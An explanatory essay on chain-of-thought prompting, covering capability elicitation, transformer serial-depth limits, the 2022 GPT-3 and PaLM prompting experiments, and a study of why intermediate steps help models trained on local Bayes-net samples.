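# Chain-of-thought prompting and its roots in human reasoning text

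## What chain-of-thought prompting is, and what it means to elicit an ability

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. The technique drew attention in 2022 because large models could often use it to solve problems that they got wrong when they answered immediately.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a word problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt opened with a solved problem about tennis balls that gave only the final answer, the model answered 27. When the tennis-ball problem included its working, the same model, without any retraining, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

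Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, adjusts the model until it predicts the next token of a large body of data well. For most language models, people wrote most of that data. A base model has only gone through pretraining. The prompt is the text that the model starts from. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples before the new question, while a zero-shot prompt includes none but may include a trigger phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Many models later go through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from scores instead of from text to copy. In reward training, the kind of reinforcement learning relevant here, the model produces many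 answers, usually an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This produces one kind of reasoning-trained model, which writes a long chain of thought without being asked.

### What a system can do and what a test shows

Elicitation is any method that makes a trained system show an ability that its default behaviour does not show. The term implies that the system already had the ability. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability, or that it has the capability but was not prompted in the right way. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, lists telling these cases apart as an open problem. It also asks how anyone could prove that a model lacks a capability without trying every possible input. In the geometric terms of *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), the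 behaviour observed so far forms a region inside the full range of what the system can do, and better elicitation enlarges that region. In the apple problem, a tester who had tried only the first prompt would have recorded a failure at two-step arithmetic.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a small example of the same gap outside arithmetic. Its main study observed three models over 300 trials under standard prompting. In 90 further trials, the prompt explicitly asked for solutions that do not work through cause and effect, and the models complied 80 to 87% of the time. They could therefore produce such solutions, whatever they did by default. The extra trials were exploratory and not preregistered, so they can show that the ability exists but provide little evidence of how strong it is.

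Success can also mislead, because an elaborate elicitation procedure may put something into the system that was not there before. The 2024 agenda raises this worry about capabilities that a model exhibits only because someone has heavily optimized the procedure. Fine-tuning on thousands of solved problems is an obvious way this could happen. A single solved problem about tennis balls may add less, but it does demonstrate a format and a style of working.

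Unlike a request for a certain kind of content, chain-of-thought prompting also changes how much computation goes into the answer. A model that fails when it answers immediately but succeeds when it uses twenty tokens may have been unable to do the calculation in one go. If so, the prompt has not uncovered a hidden ability to answer directly. The model needs room to carry out a long calculation and, as a separate requirement, must know which steps to write.

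### Room for serial computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the numbers representing each token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. Operations within a layer can run in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the layer before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can run in sequence, and a longer prompt doesn't raise that limit because it only adds parallel work.

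Writing a token gets around the limit because the top layer's output becomes a token that enters the bottom layer on the next pass. Once the model has written "3" in the apple problem, the next pass can start from the 3 without working it out again. Writing T tokens therefore takes T passes, one after another, which allows roughly T times as many sequential operations as one pass.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on this for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They bounded the longest run of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between the input and the next token. For the smallest model the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T here is the length of the whole sequence. This is 4,490 at the maximum length, compared with 11,662 for the largest model,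 which has 27 billion parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the smallest model's bound, but each extra token the model writes allows another full pass, so a chain of 100 tokens raises the bound to about 449,000.

Theorists prove more general statements by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates with any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that a transformer that answers without a chain can solve only problems in TC⁰. The result assumes a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

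Some ordinary mathematics appears to be beyond what a transformer can answer directly. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, both over a finite set of numbers. They showed that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can give all the answers directly. A transformer of constant width can solve these problems if it writes out a derivation, using five layers for the expressions and four for the equations. The impossibility result assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow slowly with the input. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The steps in the derivations look much like the working a person would write.

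How much the chain adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, bounded the gain from both sides:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What transformers can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ only |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can recognize, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
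| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine, one of the simplest serial processes, reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Under the same conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can imitate all such machines without a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Their positive results require an idealized form of attention and a slight generalization of the usual normalization step, but their upper limits hold without either. They point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

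Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers that use numbers of constant precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without a chain, such transformers fall into a still smaller class, AC⁰, which lacks the majority gate and cannot even decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. With T steps, they can compute anything a circuit of T gates can. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose a series of permutations of five objects. The models solved the task when they wrote out steps, but without steps their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate of guessing a number from one to five. A comparison group did worse when it received the same intermediate results as training labels but did not write them out before answering, which suggests that the extra labels alone do not explain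 the improvement.

These theorems describe what some transformer could do with the right weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on any transformer, however it was trained. On a suitable serial task, accuracy falls to chance for long enough inputs if filler text replaces the chain. Filler adds positions to process in parallel, but its content doesn't depend on the calculation, so it carries no intermediate result forward. As predicted, small four-layer models tested on products of up to 128 permutations were right at every length with the chain and at chance once the researchers erased it. Models trained without a chain succeeded only up to a certain length, which increased with more layers.

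The evidence from full-size models is harder to interpret. On the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems in principle. A finished chain also often contains the answer, and when He and colleagues kept only the beginning, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. The drop shows that the models relied on what they had written, but not that every problem in the set is too hard to solve in one pass.

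The apple problem almost certainly does not exceed that limit. It takes only two operations, and the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out a transformer with dozens of layers subtracting 20 and adding 6 before its first token. The answer 27 must then have more to do with what the model had learned to do in a single pass than with the depth of its architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting formal results to the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge for their field, and the apple problem is a simple example of that challenge.

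The architectural limit does matter for longer problems, and it has changed little. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-weight models, the serial depth between readable tokens largely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of the added serial computation in those models must come from writing more tokens.

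### Which steps to write

Room for more steps helps a system only if it fills that room with the right ones. The proofs and experiments above take the right steps for granted because the researchers supplied them. In the construction by Li and colleagues, each written token is the output of one gate in the target circuit. The numbers that encode each position in the text also encode which gate comes next and where to find its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, the next sublayer computes the gate, and the model writes down the result. The researchers put the entire procedure in these position codes. Their trained models also learned from chains that the researchers had designed by hand. Feng and colleagues trained on step-by-step demonstrations and state that they do not study which prompt triggers the steps.

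A worked example in a prompt can convey some of this knowledge. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) modelled how much in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*. In their model, a problem is a sequence of states, and each state leads to the next by a partly random rule. The learner counts which states followed each state in the prompt's examples and predicts the most frequent outcome. If every step follows the same rule, an example with T visible steps provides T observations of that rule, and under suitable conditions the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If every step follows a different rule, this reduction disappears.

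Noise also matters, because uncertainty builds up over the steps. If a rule picks the right one of two possible states 80% of the time, the right outcome is more probable than the wrong one by 0.6 after one step, but by only 0.36 after two. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so a learner who sees only the end result of two steps needs nearly three times as many as for one step. Counting is a crude stand-in for a language model, though, because the counter starts out knowing nothing, while a pretrained model already knows a great deal before it sees the prompt.

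The model has to supply nearly everything itself when the prompt is only "Let's think step by step", because the phrase names no steps. Human text is the natural place to look for the source of those steps, since it is full of worked sums, proofs and explanations. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) takes a strong form of this view, arguing on theoretical grounds that a chain of thought constrains the model to imitate sequential patterns from its pretraining data, and that no abstract reasoning emerges. The theory of serial computation is compatible with either side of that dispute, because a model that writes "23 − 20 = 3" can build on that intermediate result whether it produced the line by imitation or in some other way.

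Brown-Cohen and colleagues also trace the form of the chain to pretraining. A model that has learned to predict human writing should use words in roughly their human sense, which is why people can usually follow its steps. Training by reward adds pressure toward whatever steps help solve the problem. In 2026 they judged that reward training had so far shaped the chain less than pretraining, but that much more reward training could change that.

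None of this shows that human text is the only source from which a system can learn which steps to take. A system might also find useful steps through reward, learn them from the records of a search program, or not need words at all. The next eight cases, from GPT-3 and PaLM in 2022 to game-playing systems that never saw text, bear on where this knowledge comes from.

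## GPT-3 and PaLM in 2022: eight worked examples and one sentence

Researchers had neural networks writing out intermediate steps well before 2022, but mostly by training them on examples of such steps. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to solve algebra problems by writing explanations in ordinary English. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues collected a larger set of grade-school word problems with written solutions, known as GSM8K, and used it to fine-tune a pretrained model. The same year Nye and colleagues gave models a "scratchpad" for intermediate results. Models predicted the output of a Python program better when they first wrote down these results line by line than when they predicted the output directly. All three methods needed training data that included the steps, and good explanations cost much more to collect than plain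 answers.

Meanwhile, users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had found that they could get it to write out reasoning steps without training it to do so. Some of them reached the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, dates the discovery to July 2020. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when users posed them directly, but it could solve some when users set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls almost quitting several times while looking for the right set-up. The Atlantic covered the episode in April 2026.

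Early in 2021, Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* offered a possible explanation. It showed that GPT-3 could do significantly better with a well-worded zero-shot prompt than with a few-shot prompt, which would be odd if the model learned the task from the solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that in such cases the examples help the model locate a task it had already learned.

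### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues turned these scattered findings into a method that others could measure. They wrote eight short word problems with the working written out and put the same eight before every question from four sets of arithmetic problems. For a fifth set, which was multiple-choice, they used four different examples. The comparison prompt was the same except that it left out the working.

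The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of the models solved in 2022, before companies began training models to write such steps unasked. PaLM and LaMDA were Google's models, and text-davinci-002 was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
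| GPT-3, smaller version | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the task and paired with a verifier that judged its answers. Codex, OpenAI's code model, did better still, rising from 19.7% to 63.1%.

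Chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly on problems with several steps. On a set that needs only one operation per problem, PaLM 540B solved 94.1% with or without it, and GPT-3 scored two points lower with it. On MultiArith, which needs several operations per problem, it raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. This fits the idea that written steps provide room for serial computation.

Small models gained little or nothing on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, and many did worse. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at roughly 100 billion parameters, but PaLM 62B tripled its score in their own results, which suggests that the threshold depended on the model family. The smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. *NN Inner Monologue* uses simple arithmetic to show why a chain of thought would do little for a model with unreliable steps. If a model gets each step right 90%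 of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a five-step problem right 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time.

To find out why the larger model did better, the researchers read 45 wrong solutions from PaLM 62B. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood something in the question, and in 18 it had left out one step. PaLM 540B corrected a large share of both kinds of error. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. None of the eight examples in the prompt involves feet or inches, so although they showed the model that it should write steps, it must have learned this conversion in pretraining.

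In other tasks, the examples supplied the whole procedure. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With worked examples, PaLM 540B was almost always right on two-word names, compared with 7.6% of the time without them. It also got 63.0% of four-word names right, although the examples only had two-word names. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM got 0.2% of the four-word names right, so even repeating a procedure that the prompt had fully demonstrated required a large model.

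### What the controls rule out

A worked example lengthens the output, introduces equations and puts a relevant explanation in the prompt, so Wei and colleagues tested variants that kept only some of these changes. The figures below are percentages for LaMDA 137B. In the coin-flip task, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone, so guessing gives about 50%.

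| What the examples contained | GSM8K | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | – | – |
| Answer, then working | 6.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Working, then answer | 14.3 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

In the dots variant, the model wrote one dot for each character in the equation that would solve the problem. The dots contained no intermediate results, and the scores barely changed. Extra tokens alone therefore don't explain the improvement in these models, though later work found that specially trained models can make some use of filler tokens.

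The equation variant tests whether the working matters only because it produces the right formula. On GSM8K, writing only an equation did not help. One problem says that Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA wrote only an equation, it produced 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which confuses minutes with points. The expression happens to equal 9, the right answer, but the model also got the sum wrong. When it wrote sentences, it first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, and then added the two scores. On MAWPS, an easier collection of mostly one-step and two-step problems, equations raised LaMDA's score from 43.2% to 50.1%, and full sentences raised it to 57.9%. A model can turn a simple question straight into a formula, but writing sentences seems to help it interpret harder ones.

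Another control put the working after the answer to test whether worked solutions in the prompt improve even an immediate answer by activating relevant knowledge. They didn't, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the sequence of steps does more than activate knowledge. The control supports a somewhat narrower conclusion, because the working on the new question came too late to affect the answer. It can't show whether steps that come first help by carrying out a calculation or by making a relevant fact easier for the model to use.

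The quality of the steps suggests that the model is calculating, at least in arithmetic. The researchers read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions, and the logic and mathematics were sound in all but one or two. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were almost right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Bad working rarely produces a correct answer to a free-response problem because it's hard to reach the right number by chance.

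The style of the written reasoning mattered much less than its presence. Two other co-authors independently wrote out solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions, compared with 14.3% for the original. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%. Three sets of examples written by crowd workers, taken from the GSM8K training data, scored about 12.6% each. All of these beat the 6.5% LaMDA scored when the examples gave only answers.

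On less familiar tasks, it mattered more who wrote the examples. Accuracy on coin flips ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on the writer. In a preliminary test, two co-authors could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If the model already had a good procedure for reversing lists and only needed to be prompted to write steps, all three would probably have succeeded.

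### One sentence

The eight examples turned out to be mostly unnecessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues replaced them with a single sentence and called the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the start of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model then continues the answer. Asked about a boxer who throws 25 punches a minute for five rounds of three minutes, it wrote that he throws 75 punches in three minutes and 375 in five rounds. The second prompt adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to all of that text, and the model responds with a number that software can score.

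With text-davinci-002, the model solved 17.7% of MultiArith problems without the sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight solved examples without working gave only 33.8% and 15.6%. Eight examples with working did best, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but the sentence alone produced most of that improvement, though it contained no information about how to solve a word problem. However, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and fell slightly on one set of easy arithmetic problems.

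Some of the reported gains depend on how the researchers asked for the final answer. On coin flips, accuracy without the sentence was 12.8%, far worse than guessing, when the prompt ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is", but 53.8% when it ended with "The answer is". The sentence therefore appears to add 79 points with the first wording but only 34 with the second. The MultiArith gain depends less on the wording. With "The answer is", adding the sentence still raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3%.

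Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different phrases on the 600 problems in MultiArith. A selection of them shows how widely the results varied:

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
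| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| No added phrase | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

With 600 problems, the small difference between the top two could be due to chance. The third phrase comes from Reynolds and McDonell, who had demonstrated it on a simple arithmetic problem but had not measured its effect more widely.

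"First," is the most informative entry because it did about as well as "Let's think step by step" without telling the model to do anything. It is just a common way for people to begin an explanation with several parts. Most of the other successful phrases tell the model to reason, so they might work only because the model follows instructions. The low score for "Don't think. Just feel." could have the same explanation.

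### The phrase as a way of selecting a document

These results suggest that a trigger phrase works by indicating which kind of human text the model should continue. Pretraining text contains many kinds of answers to questions, including answer keys, quick replies and worked solutions. A bare question could precede any of them, but a question followed by "First," looks much more like the beginning of a worked solution, so the model continues it as one. *NN Inner Monologue* similarly speculates that models didn't write steps by default because people rarely show their work in ordinary text. On this account, a model that imitates such text usually tries to give the answer immediately, and gets it wrong when the problem is too long for one pass.

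The idea has a simple form in probabilities. Suppose that k stands for a kind of document. The probability that the model assigns to a continuation is then

P(continuation | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(continuation | k, prompt).

The first factor is the weight the prompt gives to each kind of document, and the second is what the model would write in a document of that kind. On the selection reading, the phrase mainly changes the first factor by raising the weight of worked solutions. The quality of the resulting steps depends on the second factor, which the model acquired earlier. This would explain why the phrase did little for small models, because they could start a worked solution but not write a correct one. Nobody has shown that models keep such a list of document types, so the formula is only a way to state the idea and work out its predictions.

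If worked examples also act mainly by selection, mistakes in them shouldn't matter much, as long as they still look like solutions. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, late 2022) tested this by giving models examples with invalid reasoning steps. The models still produced coherent reasoning and achieved more than 80 to 90% of their performance with valid examples. It mattered much more that the steps were relevant to the question and came in a sensible order. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn the rules of arithmetic from the prompt. The counting learner that Wang, Dong and Lei modelled would have copied the invalid steps.

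In *Text and Patterns* (2022), Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh reached a similar result by altering one component of the worked examples at a time for PaLM, GPT-3 and Codex. The components were symbols such as numbers and dates, patterns such as equations, and the surrounding text. Whether the patterns were factually correct made almost no difference. They concluded that the steps in the examples mainly show the model what to copy from the question to form an answer. But they also found that text and patterns depend on each other, because the text adds commonsense knowledge about the question and the patterns direct the output. This fits with Wei's equation control, in which equations without sentences failed on the harder problems.

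Kojima and colleagues reported a result that is harder to explain on the selection reading. When they used worked examples from CommonsenseQA as the prompt for MultiArith, accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for arithmetic examples and 78.7% for the sentence alone. If any worked solution were enough to select worked solutions in general, the commonsense examples should have done about as well as the sentence. They did better on AQuA, a set of algebra questions that are multiple-choice like the commonsense ones, where accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 22.4% for no examples and 39.0% for matching ones. The prompt evidently selects something much narrower than "a text with reasoning in it", and the answer format is part of what it selects. The selection reading can account for this by using narrower document types, but with narrow enough types it could fit almost any result, so it needs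 evidence that doesn't come from rewording prompts.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, a 2024 paper by Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou, who also co-wrote the original chain-of-thought paper, showed that a model can produce a chain of thought from a plain question. Software usually picks the model's most probable token at every position, a method called greedy decoding. Wang and Zhou changed only the first choice. They took several of the most probable first tokens and let the model continue greedily from each. The top choice often led straight to an answer, while some of the alternatives led to a chain of thought. In one example, a person has three apples and their father has two more than they do, and the question is how many they have together. The most probable continuation was 5, but a less probable first token led the model to work out that the father has 5 and the total is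 8.

These prompts included no request for steps, so the worked solution was already among the model's likely continuations. Wang and Zhou also found that when a continuation included a chain of thought, the model tended to assign a much higher probability to its final answer than to the next most likely answer. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, ranks continuations by that difference in probability, which lets it pick out the better ones without knowing the right answer.

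Of the prompt and decoding experiments, Wang and Zhou's provides the best evidence for selection, but it also shows selection's limits. Chains of thought appeared readily for tasks common in pretraining data, but less often for artificial tasks that needed many steps, where worked examples still helped by demonstrating a procedure. This agrees with the trouble two of Wei's co-authors had getting a model to reverse a list. A worked example can therefore select reasoning the model can already produce or demonstrate a procedure, and which matters more depends on how familiar the task is. Wang and Zhou tested models from 2023 and later, whose pretraining data may have included text about chain-of-thought prompting or output from models that used it, so their result doesn't establish that the same continuations were as easy to elicit from the GPT-3 of 2020.

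### Was it the instruction training?

Most of the results from Kojima and colleagues come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. That training, rather than the human text in pretraining, may have taught the model to respond to "Let's think step by step". OpenAI did not publish the full details of the training data, so outsiders could not check whether it contained similar requests followed by worked solutions.

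The researchers met this objection by running the same prompts on the original GPT-3, a base model. The table compares it with two instruction-trained versions on MultiArith, again in percentages:

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 (175 billion) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
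| Eight examples with working | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

The sentence raised the original model's score almost sixfold, to 19.0%, so instruction training cannot fully explain the effect. PaLM 540B, another base model, went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K with the same sentence. But something in OpenAI's further training must account for the gap between 19.0% and 78.7%. It may have made the model more responsive to the sentence, improved the reasoning steps, or both.

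The worked examples help to separate these possibilities. With them, the original GPT-3 solved 44.3% of the problems, so it could write correct steps far more often than its results with the sentence alone suggested. For text-davinci-001, the sentence worked better than the examples, which suggests that instruction training made a short request a much stronger cue than it had been for the base model. The later text-davinci-002 did better with every kind of prompt, including the bare question, which points to improved ability as well. Its training data also ran to June 2021 instead of October 2019, so the two versions differ in more than how well they follow instructions.

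The original GPT-3, prompted with only "Let's think step by step," would have been less than half as accurate as it could be with eight worked examples.

All of these experiments changed the prompt or the choice of the first token while the pretraining text stayed fixed. They show that large models could already write worked solutions without further training, but not which texts gave them that ability or whether they would have acquired it from text without explanations. Answering those questions requires models whose training text the experimenters control.

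## Small transformers trained on fragments of an invented world

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trained models only on lines such as "X42=1", which gave the values of variables in an invented world. The training text contained no human writing or explanations, and the models never received a reward. They were still much more accurate on some questions when they first wrote down values for other variables.

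Intermediate steps add no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why they should help. Prystawski and colleagues attribute the benefit to how facts are grouped in the training data. Suppose someone asks a model trained on Wikipedia about the climate of France's capital. The page on France names Paris but usually doesn't describe its climate, while the page on Paris does. The model has therefore rarely seen France next to "oceanic climate" and has little basis for an immediate answer. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, each step links two things that often appeared together in its training text.

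In data with this local structure, things that strongly influence each other tend to appear together, while things connected only through something else rarely do. Human experience has a similar structure, because people mostly see and hear what is near them.

### Three ways to get an estimate

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the example, one arrow runs from country to capital and another from capital to climate. For someone who already knows the capital, the country adds nothing about the climate, so

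P(climate | country) = Σ P(climate | capital) × P(capital | country),

where the sum runs over the possible capitals.

A model trained on samples from a Bayes net can estimate the probability of a target variable, given one observed variable, in three ways. In direct prediction, the prompt gives the observed value and then the target's name, and the researchers read off the probabilities the model assigns to the target's values. In scaffolded generation, the researchers list the variables connecting the two, in order from the observed variable to the target, and the model fills in a value for each before it reaches the target. In free generation, the model also chooses the variables, continuing until it names the target. Because the model samples these intermediate values at random, the researchers repeat scaffolded and free generation ten times and average the resulting probabilities.

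Direct prediction corresponds to answering immediately, and free generation corresponds to a zero-shot chain of thought. The reasoning gap is how much more accurate estimates are when made through intermediate steps than when made directly.

### Why chaining reduces the error

Prystawski and colleagues proved that the gap exists in a simple case. The variables form a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → … → Y_N, and every training sample shows just two neighbours. The model q minimizes

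R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q).

In this formula, p is the distribution of the training data, u is the uniform distribution, in which all sequences are equally likely, and H is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model's predictions fit a distribution. The uniform term moves the model's predictions toward equal probabilities. According to the theorem, the scaffolded estimate has a smaller squared bias than the direct one for any two variables that aren't neighbours. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many random draws.

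The proof begins by working out what the best possible q looks like. For two neighbours, both terms of R(q) apply, and the minimum is a weighted average of the true conditional probability and an even guess. If each variable has m possible values and w is the weight on the truth, the model's estimate is

w × (true probability) + (1 − w) × 1/m.

Two variables further apart never occur in the same sample, so the direct estimate contains only the uniform term and is exactly 1/m. Chaining the neighbour estimates gives another weighted average of the true probability and 1/m, where the weight on the true probability, W, is the product of the weights along the chain. The squared bias of the chained estimate is (1 − W)² times that of the direct estimate. Since W is above zero, chaining reduces the bias whenever the true probability differs from 1/m.

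The proof also assumes that an even guess about one variable leads to an even guess about the next. Prystawski and colleagues note that they could relax this condition if models fell back on each value's overall frequency (its marginal probability) instead of an even guess.

A chain of three binary variables, A → B → C, shows the size of the effect. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let each later variable copy the one before it with probability 0.9. If A is 1, C is also 1 when both copies succeed or both fail:

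P(C = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose the uniform term has a weight of one tenth. The model then learns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 for each link instead of 0.9. It has never seen A and C together, so its direct estimate is 0.5. Chaining gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76. The true value is 0.82, so chaining reduces the error from 0.32 to about 0.06.

The same calculation for longer chains shows how the benefit changes with distance:

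| Links between the two variables | True probability | Chained estimate | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

After ten noisy links, the starting value is a poor predictor of the final value, so giving each possible value equal probability is already nearly right. Intermediate steps therefore help most when the links are strong.

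Averaging over chains also matters. In the three-variable example, a single chain gives 0.86 if the model writes B = 1 and 0.14 if it writes B = 0, so only an average over several chains can approach 0.76. In the experiments below, estimates from one or two chains were worse than direct prediction, and they became better only with more than three. Averaging matters less when the links are almost certain. A model that has learned France's capital will write "Paris" nearly every time, so one chain is enough.

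### A hundred variables

The researchers built Bayes nets with 100 binary variables and 100 arrows placed at random. They chose the probabilities so that connected variables usually influenced each other strongly, because with weak links a model could have scored well by ignoring the observed variable and giving the target's overall frequency. In each net they selected 25 pairs of variables that had no arrow between them but were still highly informative about each other, and they never put both members of a pair in the same training sample. Of 100 such nets, they kept the 10 with the most informative pairs.

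To produce a local sample, software picked a variable at random and collected all variables within a few arrows of it. It then dropped each variable with probability 0.2, because an observer can miss even nearby things. The sample listed the remaining variables and their values in random order. A line at the top named the last variable in the list as the target.

The researchers generated a million samples per net and trained a 10-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on them from random weights. They measured the mean squared error of its estimates for the 25 held-out pairs. Two control conditions used the same nets but different samples. In the wrong-locality condition, the neighbourhoods came from a different net, so variables still appeared in regular clusters, but the clusters were unrelated to which variables influenced each other. In the fully observed condition, each sample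 included nearly all 100 variables, with one member of each held-out pair removed.

| Training samples | Did free generation clearly beat direct prediction on held-out pairs? | How often the model's own steps separated the two variables | Direct prediction error on pairs seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local neighbourhoods | Yes | 70% | 0.004 |
| Neighbourhoods from the wrong net | No | 34% | 0.052 |
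| Nearly all variables | No | 69% | 0.013 |

A set of steps separates two variables if, once the values of those steps are known, the observed variable gives no further information about the target. For example, Paris separates France and the climate. The last column covers strongly related pairs that the researchers did not hold out. The researchers varied neighbourhood size in two ways, which gave similar results, and the errors for local and wrong neighbourhoods come from one of them.

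In the local condition, free generation did almost as well as scaffolded generation, so the models had learned both which variables to write and what values to give them. Free generation performed this well even though 30% of its chains did not completely separate the two variables. Steps through randomly chosen irrelevant variables gave no such improvement, which rules out extra text as the cause.

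The controls show that good intermediate steps help only if the model has also learned accurate links between variables. Fully observed models separated the variables about as often as local ones, probably because their long lists tended to include the right variables by chance, but they gained little from it. Models trained on the wrong neighbourhoods had mostly seen variables with little influence on each other, so they hadn't learned reliable links to chain together.

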